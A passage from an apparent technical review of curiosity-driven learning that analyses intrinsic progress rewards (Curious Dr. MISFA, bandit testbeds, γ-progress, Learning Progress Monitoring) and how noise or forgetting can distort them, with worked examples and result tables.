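|---|---|---|
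| 2-Tag | repeatedly rewrites a string of letters | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | updates a row of cells according to their neighbours | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | a programming language with eight instructions, seven of them used here | about 2.3 billion |

Many outputs came from several programs, some shorter but slower than others. For these outputs, the researchers could trace how the shortest description got shorter as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the average remaining improvement shrank towards zero as the time since the last improvement grew. The algorithmic prior again predicted the most further improvement. The speed prior predicted more than it did in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

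These tests cover very short programs, and the researchers found the best descriptions by trying every program. A neural network or robot follows a single path of learning and may miss descriptions that an exhaustive search would find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-tuned learner stays close to the best possible curve, but they don't test this. They also don't compare an agent that chooses the stream with the most recent progress to one that chooses the stream with the most progress, which would show whether the difference matters in practice.

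## How the stream-choosing policy became unstable, and the repair

In its early tests, Curious Dr. MISFA settled on a stream and stayed until it had finished a module. *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (Kompella and Wiskott, 2017) reports a case in which the agent leaves its best stream with the module only partly trained, then does the same at the next one. Kompella and Wiskott traced the fault to the way the agent stores its reward estimates, and redesigned the system as version 2.0.

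### An old estimate overtakes a new one

In version 1.0, each of the agent's reward estimates is a moving average that gives the latest reward a weight of α. Each episode updates only the estimate for the move the agent just made. This works while the agent chooses at random, because it keeps returning to every stream and updating every estimate. Once it settles on one stream, the estimate for that stream falls as the module learns and progress shrinks. The estimates for the other streams date from the random phase, when the module still had plenty to learn, and nothing lowers them. If one of them is higher than the estimate for the current stream, the agent switches, whether or not the module has finished learning from the current stream.

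The numbers below are invented. They begin at the end of the random phase, with α at 0.5, and cover only the episodes in which the agent stays on the same stream. The reward halves each time it stays, and switching earns no reward.

| Stay | Stream | Reward | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
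| 2 | A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | A | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | B | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | A | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After two episodes on A, the agent switches to B because B's old estimate is now the highest. After one episode on B, A's estimate is higher than B's again. By the end, A has the lowest estimate of the three, although it was the easiest stream to learn. Each switch also undoes some of what the single unfinished module has learned.

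A smaller α delays the problem. With α = 0.1, the estimate for A would stay above 0.40 until the sixth consecutive episode. By then the reward would have fallen to about 0.01, and the module might well be finished.

As a safeguard in version 1.0, Kompella added a second reward that grows as the module's clustering error approaches the threshold for freezing it. In his plots, the reward for staying rises shortly before the agent finishes its first module. He needed the second reward because the agent's two aims, fast progress and a low error, are "partially conflicting", as a module has less room to improve the better it gets. But this reward grows late, and his proof that the module converges relies on it only near the threshold. The proof does not rule out that the agent leaves after progress has faded and before the second reward has grown.

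### The failing test

Kompella and Wiskott showed the fault with the three oscillating streams from Kompella's thesis. The agent received 100 observations per decision. The share of random decisions started at a nominal 1.2, which counts as 100%, and shrank by 0.2% per decision. When it reached 80%, the program set it to zero.

Under this schedule the agent makes about 90 fully random decisions and another 110 that are mostly random, and then always follows its policy. In the run plotted in the paper, staying on the easiest stream had the highest estimate when the random decisions stopped. That estimate then fell while the others stayed the same. It dropped below the estimate for the second stream before the module had converged, so the policy switched to that stream, where the same thing happened.

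The sudden end to random decisions probably matters a lot. In his thesis, Kompella used version 1.0 on the same three streams and got the right order in all 20 trials. In those trials, the random share took about 360 decisions to fall from 90% to 5%, so the agent kept updating its other estimates while the module was learning. His α was also only about 0.02, so an estimate took about 35 unrewarded stays to halve. The 2017 paper doesn't give the α for its failing test or the number of runs that failed. It shows that version 1.0 can become unstable, but not how often this happens with reasonable settings.

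### A reward for settling down

Version 2.0 no longer uses clustering. It measures how far the module's weights move after each observation and averages this over a batch. With m as the average movement, the reward is

reward = (m in the last batch − m in this batch) + β exp(−m² / 2σ²)

The first term is the curiosity reward, which is positive when the weights are slowing down. Kompella and Wiskott call the second the expert reward. It is close to zero while the weights are moving quickly and approaches β as they stop, so it becomes the main reward as the curiosity reward shrinks. A larger σ makes this happen earlier. With σ at 0.0009, an average movement of 0.0027 gives about 1% of β, and a movement of 0.0009 gives 61%. With σ at 0.008, a movement of 0.0027 gives 94%.

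This reward depends on whether the weights have stopped changing, so a module can earn it without learning anything. By the formula, a constant stream should earn the full expert reward, because nothing in it would keep the weights changing. A later test included a stream of zeros, and the agent did not settle on it, but the paper does not explain why.

### Averaging over the whole table

The more important change is to the reward table. At the t-th update, the agent multiplies every estimate by (1 − 1/t) and adds 1/t times the latest reward to the entry for the move it just made.

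Kompella and Wiskott attribute the stability of version 2.0 to the fact that each reward now modifies the whole table. This can't be the full explanation, because version 1.0 also rescaled the whole table after each update to keep its overall size constant. Rescaling changes all the numbers but not their order. The difference becomes clear if we write out what the new rule computes:

estimate for a move = total reward from that move so far / t

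Since t is the same for every entry, the order depends only on the totals. While the agent stays on stream A, any positive reward, however small, raises A's total, and the other totals don't change. So stream B cannot overtake A just because A's rewards shrink.

Suppose that after 30 random decisions the agent has stayed five times on each stream and earned totals of 3.0 on A, 2.0 on B and 1.0 on C. The estimates are 0.100, 0.067 and 0.033. The agent then stays on A four more times, earning 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, as in the table. The estimate for A rises to 0.110, while the estimate for B falls to 0.059.

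The drawback is that these numbers no longer estimate the next reward. If stream A turned into noise after the random decisions had ended, its rewards would average about zero and its total would hardly change. The agent would then stay there indefinitely, unless its losses there outweighed its earlier gains or the program froze the module. Version 2.0 therefore depends heavily on recognising when a module is finished.

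### When to freeze a module

The test for this uses a measure of how fast an output y varies:

η(y) = (1/2π) √(average squared rate of change of y / variance of y)

For a sine wave, η is the number of cycles per time step. The hidden signal in the easiest stream goes through four cycles in 500 steps, so a module that has learned it has an η of 0.008. The program freezes a module once η has almost stopped changing for every output. The threshold for this change is usually between 0.0004 and 0.001.

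The test checks for an output with a steady speed, which need not be slow. White noise also has a steady speed, with an η of about 0.23, so a module trained on noise could in principle pass if the average is long enough. Variation in the measured speed from one batch to the next presumably prevents this.

Version 2.0 uses the same measure to recognise streams it has already learned. Each frozen module keeps a record of how much its η normally varies between batches. If a new batch gives a value within two standard deviations of what the module usually produces, the program treats the batch as familiar and doesn't train on it. (If the values follow a normal distribution, about one familiar batch in twenty will still count as new.)

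Unlike the old clustering method, the new tests don't rely on a variable such as the robot's shoulder angle, so the robot can learn about events unrelated to its posture.

### Results with stationary streams

Version 2.0 remained stable under the schedule that had made version 1.0 fail. Kompella and Wiskott then ran it 20 times on the same three streams, each time until it had learned all of them. In every run, it finished the modules in order of difficulty and learned the best policy for staying and switching.

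These 20 runs don't show an advantage over version 1.0, which had achieved the same order in Kompella's own 20 trials. They also used a gentler schedule than the failing test. The random share took about 400 decisions to reach 80%, twice as many as before, and then shrank by 5% per decision instead of dropping to zero.

The second experiment used a simulated iCub beside a table with three moving objects. The robot could turn its head to the left, centre or right. Each position gave it a stream of 128 × 48-pixel greyscale images, and the views overlapped.

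| Object | How it moved | Main view | Result in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jumped between two positions on one axis at a fixed rate, and randomly on the other | left | learned first |
| 2 | randomly on both axes | centre | never learned |
| 3 | wandered, more slowly on one axis than on the other | right | learned second |

The first module's output indicated which of the two positions object 1 was in, and the second module's output followed object 3 along its slower axis. The agent kept exploring but never finished a third module.

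Kompella and Wiskott argue that version 1.0 would have had difficulty here because the objects moved independently of the robot, so its joint angles could not help to sort the outputs. They did not run version 1.0 for comparison. They suggest that the robot could use what it had learned to interact with the objects, but leave this for later work.

### The point of no return

In both experiments, the order of difficulty was fixed from the start. To test what happens when it changes, Kompella and Wiskott began with a stream of zeros and the two harder oscillating streams. The best policy was to stay on the second stream, which had a half-life of 178 updates. Once the share of random decisions had fallen to a chosen level, they replaced the zeros with the easiest stream, which had a half-life of 68 updates. They tried 14 levels between 100% and 10%, with ten runs at each.

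The agent switched to the new stream if the change came early and kept its old choice if it came late. The outcome varied between runs only when the change came close to the boundary between early and late. Kompella and Wiskott call this boundary the point of no return and express it as the share of decisions that were still random.

The expert reward made the point of no return come earlier, when 89% of decisions were still random with σ at 0.008, compared with 65% with σ at zero, which removes the expert reward. A larger σ rewards the agent sooner for a module that is starting to settle, which favors the stream it is already learning. The learning rate and the number of observations per decision made little difference, except that with only ten observations the point of no return moved to 98%, perhaps because the agent could no longer estimate its rewards properly.

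These percentages are a poor guide to how much time passed. According to the paper, its settings were similar to those of the earlier tests. If the schedule was the same as in the 20 runs, the random share took about 118 decisions to fall from 90% to 80%, but only four more to fall to 65%.

Even without the expert reward, the policy can reach a point from which it cannot recover, probably because of the averaging rule. Suppose the agent has stayed 50 times on the old stream for a reward of 0.02 each time, a total of 1.0, and the new stream gives a reward of 0.04 per stay. If the agent stays equally often on both, the new stream's total catches up after 50 more stays on each. If it stays more than twice as often on the old stream, the new stream's total never catches up, even though its reward per stay is twice as large.

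This imbalance appears long before random decisions end. With three streams and 80% random decisions, an agent whose policy favors one stream will in the long run stay there 2.25 times as often as on either of the others, because it reaches that stream more often and is more likely to remain once there.

Kompella and Wiskott count both outcomes as stable because the policy settles consistently on one stream or the other. This is reasonable if stability only means that the policy stops changing. But the system's stated goal is to learn the easiest remaining stream first, and an agent past the point of no return fails to do that.

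Keeping the old choice can still be sensible if the agent has already learned a good part of the module. Suppose learning times are proportional to the half-lives, so the old stream takes 178 units of time and the new one 68, and an agent that leaves a module must later restart it from scratch. An agent that leaves finishes the two modules after 68 and 246 units, or 157 on average. An agent that stays and needs r more units for the old module finishes after r and r + 68, or r + 34 on average. Staying is better if r is below 123, meaning the agent has completed more than about 31% of the old module.

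The agent in the experiment seems to commit earlier than that. When 89% of its decisions are random, it is still moving among all three streams, and the speed of its module's outputs is still changing rapidly. It would lose little partial learning by switching, so staying is better described as a failure to adapt. The harm is probably modest, because the agent can learn the easier stream next. Kompella and Wiskott report only the policy for the first module, and they tested only one kind of change. Turning the chosen stream into noise would be a more serious test, because the averaging rule gives the agent little reason to leave.

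### Following the rewards without abandoning the module

Luciw and colleagues had already stated in 2013 that the policy must adapt faster than the module learns, which is half of the condition for a stable system. The same need arises when a program learns the intrinsic reward itself. In *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019), an agent practises between scored matches in which it must carry trash to a bin and come back for more. At first it has to learn the way to the bin, but after 200 matches the most useful practice reward encourages it to learn the way back.

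Fast adaptation isn't enough. In the first table, a larger α would make the estimate for A more accurate, but the agent would leave A at least as soon because its estimates for the other streams would still be out of date. Even with perfect estimates, an agent that always chose the largest immediate reward could leave a module half finished. Bandit algorithms designed for changing rewards can help track them, but they generally don't account for the damage that visiting another stream does to a shared module.

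One solution is to let the agent leave a task without losing what it learned there. *Control What You Can* (2019) updates its estimates one at a time, much as version 1.0 does, but trains a separate policy for each task, so practising one task doesn't overwrite another. It also chooses tasks with probabilities proportional to their estimates. With estimates of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, it would choose the three tasks 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. No task with a positive estimate drops out, so the agent keeps getting chances to correct old estimates.

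Curious Dr. MISFA has to concentrate on one stream instead. In both versions, the timing depends on a preset schedule that reduces the share of random decisions, regardless of how reliable the estimates are or how much the module has learned. Kompella's thesis reports a test of version 1.0 with ten streams, in which the agent learned the easiest stream first in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the random decisions ran out before the estimates were in the right order, and the agent settled on the third-easiest stream. Kompella's remedy is to reduce the random share more slowly, which lengthens the search before every module.

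## Telling progress from noise in bandit and game experiments

Curious Dr. MISFA never finished a module for a stream of noise, but its designers had given it a threshold or a test for deciding when a module was done. In principle a progress reward works without one, because an unlearnable stream offers no progress, but the agent has to measure progress from noisy samples. Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards on one simple task to see which ones noise would distort. Hou and colleagues later tested a single progress reward in mazes and video games.

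### A bandit with four sources

In Linke's testbed, each action draws a number from one source and updates that source's learner. The learner's prediction is a single weight w, which it moves part of the way towards each new number c:

w ← w + α(c − w)

Here α is the step size. The main problem has four sources. One always gives the same number. Another, the drifter, changes by a random amount with variance 0.1 at every time step, whether or not the agent is observing it. The other two are distractors, which give only noise with mean zero and variance 1.

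The agent should sample the constant source a few times and the distractors for somewhat longer, until it has learned that their mean is zero. After that it should mostly watch the drifter, because its prediction for that source keeps going out of date. Linke and colleagues scored the agent on how far all four of its predictions were from the true means.

They used two bandit algorithms to choose actions. The gradient bandit keeps a preference for each action and raises it when the action's reward is above the running average. It then converts the preferences into probabilities. With preferences of 2, 1, 0 and 0, it picks the four actions about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. Dynamic Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible mean rewards for each action, draws one value from each range and picks the action with the highest value. It discounts old rewards, so the ranges never shrink to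 a point. Both algorithms keep trying actions that look poor, without the preset schedule of random decisions that Curious Dr. MISFA needed.

The table shows where the gradient bandit ended up under nine of the rewards, first with a fixed step size and then with an adaptive one.

| Reward | What it measures | Fixed step size | Adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | size of the latest error | noise | highest error of all |
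| Error reduction | change from one error to the next | all sources about equally | no useful preference |
| Error derivative | change in the average squared error between two windows | drifter, with careful tuning | all sources about equally |
| Expected error | size of the average signed error | drifter | all sources about equally |
| Unexpected demon error | the same, divided by the spread of the errors | drifter | drifter |
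| Variance of prediction | how much the prediction has varied | drifter | drifter |
| Uncertainty change | change in that variance | drifter | drifter |
| Bayesian surprise | how far a belief about the mean has shifted | noise | drifter |
| Weight change | how far the prediction has just moved | noise | drifter |

A tenth reward, the change in the step size, makes sense only if the step size can adapt. The other four rewards were the absolute error, the positive part of the error, the variance of the error and the signed fall in the variance of the predictions. They did so badly that Linke and colleagues left them out of their plots.

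Error reduction failed because the paper's formula rewards the absolute difference between two successive raw errors. A learner that already knows a distractor's mean would still earn about 1.13 per visit, because two random draws usually differ. Linke and colleagues attribute this reward to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. But his confidence module averages many errors, and his reward subtracts increases in error, so we can learn little about his design from this result.

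The error derivative comes from Oudeyer and Kaplan's robots, again with an absolute value added. Only one of twelve combinations of window settings led the agent to the drifter, and only when the learners were slow. With a step size of 0.031, a learner that constantly watches the drifter lags so far behind that its squared error averages 1.63, compared with 1.02 on a distractor. With a step size of 0.25, the averages are 0.23 and 1.14. Larger errors vary more from one window to the next, so the agent probably found the drifter because its learner was tracking it poorly.

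A second problem, in which the sources swapped places after 50,000 steps, showed the same trade-off. With the unexpected demon error as the reward and a very small step size, the agent's choices looked close to ideal, but it still learned poorly, with a prediction error of 1.376. With a large step size, its choices were worse but its error was only 0.313.

These are also best-case results. Linke and colleagues tried more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, ran each 200 times, and reported the settings with the lowest true error. A real agent can't tune itself this way because it doesn't know the true means.

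### Why noise keeps moving a fixed-step learner

Weight change, the simplest of the rewards, equals the step size times the absolute error, α|c − w|. It should fall to zero once there is nothing left to learn, but with a fixed step size it never does, just as the earlier coin kept giving a reward of 0.05 per flip.

Suppose a source gives normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, and α is 0.1. The learner's prediction then has a variance of about 1.3. Adding the noise's variance of 25 gives 26.3, so the gap between draw and prediction has a standard deviation of √26.3, or 5.13. The average absolute gap is about 0.80 times that, or 4.09, and the prediction moves by a tenth of the gap, or 0.41 on average. The agent therefore receives an average reward of 0.41 per step for as long as it watches, even though its prediction never improves.

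The testbed's distractors are less noisy, with a standard deviation of 1, but the same calculation gives 0.082 per step for watching one of them and 0.058 for watching the drifter, so an agent rewarded for weight change will prefer the distractors. A step size below 0.05 would reverse the ranking, but at 0.05 the learner's squared error on the drifter is already twice what it is at 0.1.

### Learners that slow down when they can't improve

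Linke and colleagues concluded that the problem was in the learner. They call a learner introspective if it learns faster when progress is possible and stops updating when it isn't.

A plain average meets half of this definition of introspective. After 100 draws, each new draw counts for only 1/101 of the estimate, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 moves it by about 0.04, and after 1,000 draws by about 0.004. But it would also slow down on the drifter, where the old draws are out of date.

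The researchers instead used Autostep, an existing method that adjusts each learner's step size from the signs of its errors. It raises the step size when the errors keep the same sign, because the prediction is lagging behind its target, and lowers it when the signs keep alternating, because the prediction is probably moving back and forth around the right value. Suppose it sets the step size to 0.001 on a distractor and 0.5, the highest its update allows, on the drifter. The weight-change reward is then about 0.0008 per step for the distractor and 0.15 for the drifter. On the constant source the step size stays high, but the error soon reaches zero, so the reward does too.

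With Autostep, weight change gave the lowest prediction error on the four-source problem (0.108), closely followed by unexpected demon error (0.109) and uncertainty change (0.110). Prediction error was 0.124 with the error derivative and 0.292 with squared error. Overall, errors were about half those with fixed step sizes. The rewards behaved similarly under dynamic Thompson sampling, except that the error derivative no longer worked even with fixed step sizes.

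A harder problem with eight sources separated the rewards more clearly. Two sources were constant, three were noisy and two drifted. The eighth stayed constant for about 200 steps at a time and then jumped by about 10. Agents rewarded for Bayesian surprise or the variance of prediction chose the jumping source nearly all the time, and ended up with higher error than an agent choosing uniformly at random. An agent rewarded for weight change divided its time among the jumping source and the two drifting ones, and had the lowest error of all. Linke and colleagues suggest that Bayesian surprise failed because their version assumed the wrong kind of distribution.

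There is a theoretical reason to expect weight change to work. If a learner holds a bell-shaped belief about a mean, with a fixed variance σ², the distance between its beliefs before and after an observation is

(change in w)² / 2σ²

The expected value of this distance is the information gain. Weight change therefore roughly measures information gain if the learner moves by about as much as the evidence justifies. A learner with a fixed step size moves much further than that when it trains on noise.

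The results give less support to rewarding progress in the strict sense, meaning only a fall in error. A learner that tracks the drifter well has a steady error, since each update only makes up for the latest drift. An agent rewarded for falling errors therefore gets nothing for tracking it, even though its prediction would soon be useless if it stopped. The clearest evidence comes from two rewards based on the variance of recent predictions. The signed version, which rewards only a fall in variance, did badly, while the absolute version was among the best. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that models of human curiosity should use absolute values too. However, the error derivative also uses an absolute value and still failed with introspective learners, so taking the absolute value isn't enough.

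Whether the agent should watch the drifter so much depends on the task. The drifter moves in random steps, so the agent never learns a rule that would let it predict the drifter without watching. Linke's task requires up-to-date predictions, so constant watching is correct. If the aim were to build a lasting model of the world, a screen whose brightness drifted at random could trap the same agent almost as well as static traps an agent rewarded for prediction error.

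Autostep also has to work on learners with millions of weights. Linke and colleagues expect the idea to scale but tested it only on learners that each estimate a single number. *Measuring Learning Progress via Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) proposes a related signal for neural networks. It multiplies the change that a new observation would make to each weight by a running average of earlier changes. Changes caused by noise point in conflicting directions, so they should largely cancel in the average.

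### Comparing a network with its older self

A designer can also improve the measurement of progress without changing the learner. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) does this for an agent in a simulated room. The agent stands in the centre and can only turn. Each quarter of the room contains spheres that behave in one way: they stay still, move back and forth, wander at random, or act like living things, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. The agent sees at most one behaviour at a time, so it has four data streams to choose from.

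The agent's reward, called γ-progress, subtracts the prediction network's error from the error that an older copy of it makes on the same observation. After each training update, the program moves the old network slightly towards the new one:

old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × new weights

Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995. If the new network stopped changing, its distance from the old one would halve about every 1,400 updates, so the agent continues to get some reward after it has finished learning. An earlier method, δ-progress, keeps an exact copy of the network from δ updates ago. This requires storing δ copies, and Kim and colleagues found more than three impractical. They tested it with δ set to 1, but the two networks were then often too similar for the difference to be useful.

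This measure has two advantages when outcomes are noisy. As in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the agent measures its error before it trains on the outcome, so it can't earn anything by memorising noise. The old network is also an average of many earlier ones, in which random movements cancel. In the one-weight example with a variance of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the new prediction's squared error on fresh noise averages 1.053 and the old one's is close to 1.000, so the agent would get about −0.05 per step for watching noise. Kim's networks and error measure were more complicated, but the same effect may have helped there.

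The researchers compared γ-progress with δ-progress and three rewards that do not measure progress. Random network distillation (RND) rewards the agent for states on which a network fails to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialised one. Disagreement rewards it when several networks make different predictions, and the raw-error reward is the prediction error itself. The performance columns show final performance (one divided by the final error) as a multiple of that of an agent turning at random. "Mixed room" had one behaviour of each kind, and "noisy room" had three random wanderers and one living thing. The last column shows for how many of the eight kinds of lifelike behaviour the agent was drawn to noise significantly more than the random agent was.

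| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Drawn to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Raw error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

Disagreement failed because the networks never converged on the same prediction for the random wanderers. The δ-progress agent did not have this problem, but in seven of the eight cases it divided its attention much as the random agent did. The γ-progress agent typically looked at the lifelike spheres early on, then looked at them less as its predictions became accurate.

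The size of the advantage is uncertain. The figure of 13.79 has a standard error of 5.29, and the plotted results come from the best five of ten runs. The agent also received the spheres' positions rather than camera images, and its designers specified which spheres affected each other. When they gave it one network for all the spheres, it learned much less well.

### What people do

Hou and colleagues say that a study of human learners inspired their method. In that study, *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game in which they guessed which of two foods a monster would like. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest, one visible feature decided the answer. The second added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the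 answers were random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players could choose which family to play in each of the next 250 rounds.

The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal. The first group spent 36.92% of its free rounds on the random family, compared with 23.43% for the second group, which preferred the easiest family. The instruction to learn therefore led players to spend more time on the family they couldn't learn, although they still did slightly better overall.

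Ten and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's choices that scored each family by a weighted sum of the player's recent success and recent progress. Success was the number of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family, and progress was the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. For over 70% of the players in each group, this model fitted better than models based on success alone or progress alone.

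Some people's choices depended mainly on progress, while others preferred families with low success. In the first group, 64.29% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 34.98% in the second. This fits the theory that attention to progress keeps learners from wasting time on noise. But the researchers grouped people by their choices in the same game, so the comparison doesn't show that following progress caused the better results. Players who were already close to mastering the third family had reason to stay with it, which would make their choices look as if progress had guided them.

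Fifteen rounds is also a small sample. On the random family, where each guess has a 50% chance of being right, the success rates in groups of seven and eight rounds will typically differ by about 0.26 by chance alone. A person who relied only on this measure would often see progress where there was none.

Later studies used patterns that were noisy but still learnable. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay with an activity when they were making more progress. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference in 102 four-year-olds.

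### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues published their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), in 2025 and presented a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026. LPM uses two networks: a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and an error model, which predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update.

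At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It acts, sees the next observation and calculates ε, the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error.
2. It stores the observation in one memory and ε in another, which has a fixed size and discards its oldest entries.
3. It calculates the intrinsic reward, which is zero until the second memory is full and after that is r = g − ε, where g is the error model's estimate for the current observation and action.
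4. It adds β times this reward to any reward from the game and updates its policy.

Every N steps, the agent also retrains the dynamics model and the error model from their memories. The error model learns from errors recorded before the retraining, so its estimate always lags behind the dynamics model. This lag makes it possible to measure learning progress. On a learnable stream, the new error is lower than the error model predicts, so r is positive. On noise that the agent already knows, the new and predicted errors are equal on average.

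The design resembles Schmidhuber's, but his reward was the difference between two averages, both output by the confidence module. LPM compares an average with a single new error, so each reward depends partly on chance. For one noisy number, the logarithm of the squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than the reward for reducing the error by a factor of eight. The logarithm varies less for an image, because an image's error is an average over many pixels. If all 57,600 values of a small colour image had independent noise, the standard deviation would be only about 0.006. It is larger for a television that shows a different photograph each time, because some photographs are harder to predict than others.

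The logarithm also makes the reward depend on the proportion by which the error falls. An error that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.69, and so does one that falls from 0.008 to 0.004. The infant in the first example, whose error in predicting her hand halved with each visit, would get 0.69 every time if we treat those errors as mean squared errors, so she would never get bored with it. In practice a network's error stops falling at some point, but until then the agent may keep working on details that hardly matter.

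New places can cause the opposite problem. If the agent enters a room unlike any it has seen, the error model may predict a small error, as in familiar rooms, while the actual error is large. The reward is then negative until the error model learns to predict the larger error, much like the penalty a badly initialised confidence module could give.

### A lower bound is not a ranking

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about information gain. They assume that the probability of the data under a model depends only on the model's mean squared error, through

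log-probability = −c × log(mean squared error) + a constant

where c is half the number of observations in the simplest case. They define an idealised reward as the average log error over all the models the agent considered possible beforehand, minus the log error of a model that fits the data well. The theorem states that

idealised reward ≥ information gain / c

and that, under a mild condition, one is zero exactly when the other is. The proof is sound. However, Hou and colleagues go on to call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more information never earns less reward. A lower bound does not guarantee this.

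Suppose there are 20 observations, so c is 10. In the first situation, the agent starts with two equally likely models, whose errors turn out to be 0.1 and 0.8. The idealised reward is half of ln 8, or 1.04, and the agent gains almost exactly one bit by finding out which model is right. In the second, it starts with four equally likely models, one with an error of 0.1 and three with errors of 0.2. The reward is three quarters of ln 2, or 0.52, but the agent gains about 1.97 bits. Both situations satisfy the theorem, but the agent receives half as much reward in the second, even though it gains nearly twice as much information.

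The idealised reward also differs from the one LPM calculates because the theorem averages over possible models, whereas LPM's error model averages over recorded errors. The idealised reward is never negative, but LPM's can be after an unlucky observation.

A second theorem is meant to show that the averaging is necessary, because comparing the new model with a single earlier one could give a negative reward even when the agent had gained information. The proof requires an earlier model that fits the data better than the new one. But Hou and colleagues say that in practice they take the new model to be the best-fitting one, so no earlier model could fit better. The argument might still apply to a network that hasn't been trained to the best fit, but a negative reward would then correctly indicate that the network had got worse.

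### Digits, mazes and games

The first experiment used two streams of handwritten digits. In one, an image of a 0 was always followed by the same image. In the other, an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward was similar for both streams at first and fell to about zero after roughly 150 training steps. The random stream was probably rewarding at first because the network could still learn what an average digit looks like.

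Hou and colleagues compared this with two other methods. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, by Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, describes the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), which estimates how unpredictable each outcome is and subtracts this from the prediction error. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were unequal for the two streams until then. The other method, EDT, rewards an agent for reaching states far from those it remembers from the same episode. It kept favouring the random digits.

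The second experiment counted how many of the 2,176 possible states an agent visited in a three-dimensional maze with three rooms. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. A third version had no added noise. Over ten runs, LPM visited an average of 1,434.0 states with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 with the photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Its average across all three versions was 1,347.6, 7.6% ahead of the next best method. The paper's text says that LPM did best in every version, but without noise EDT reached 1,276.1 states and LPM reached about 1,269, a figure calculated from LPM's overall average and its other two results.

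The gains in noisy settings may also come with worse performance in quiet ones. Hou and colleagues tested seven methods on a simulated car in a valley, dividing its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells.

| Method | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME, another similarity-based bonus | 89.2% | 32.5% |
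| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in a learned feature space | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but it ranked only fifth without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points over only five runs. The last method is meant to be robust to noise because it predicts only the features of an observation that the agent can control, but its performance dropped the most. Elmoznino and colleagues think that learning features that reliably exclude noise is an open problem.

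In the Atari games, the agent also received the game's own rewards, and standing still again produced a random photograph in the noisy versions. LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME scored highest in *Space Invaders* without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million. LPM's intrinsic reward had been fading but rose sharply when the agent entered an unfamiliar part of the game, so any penalty for new places did not stop LPM there.

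None of these comparisons included another progress reward. RND, EDT and AMA reward novelty or surprise, so LPM's results against them support measuring improvement in general, but don't show that the error model measures it better than an older copy of the network would. Hou and colleagues considered keeping such a copy and rejected it because of their second theorem. But a copy has an advantage that the error model lacks. Both networks are tested on the same observation, so much of the chance variation from a random image cancels. Testing LPM against γ-progress in the same noisy maze would show whether this advantage outweighs the objection based on the theorem.

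## Being paid twice by forgetting and relearning

Like noise, forgetting and relearning can earn an agent a progress reward without useful learning. A neural network that trains on new data often gets worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If it then relearns the old material, its error falls a second time. Whether the agent gets a second reward depends on how it counts increases in error and which data it measures them on.

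### Always measuring on the same data

Suppose the agent measures its learner on one fixed set of test data, and the errors after successive training steps are e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on. With signed progress and a discount factor γ, the total reward has the same form as for the robot that could shut its eyes to static:

total = e₀ − (1 − γ)(e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …)

This is because each error after the first appears in two rewards. For instance, e₁ enters the first reward as −e₁ and the second as +γe₁, which adds up to −(1 − γ)e₁. Unlike the robot, an agent with fixed test data can lower the errors only by learning and keep them low only by remembering. If it knows everything, forgets it all in one step and relearns it in the next, then with γ at 0.9 it earns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, while doing nothing would have earned 0.

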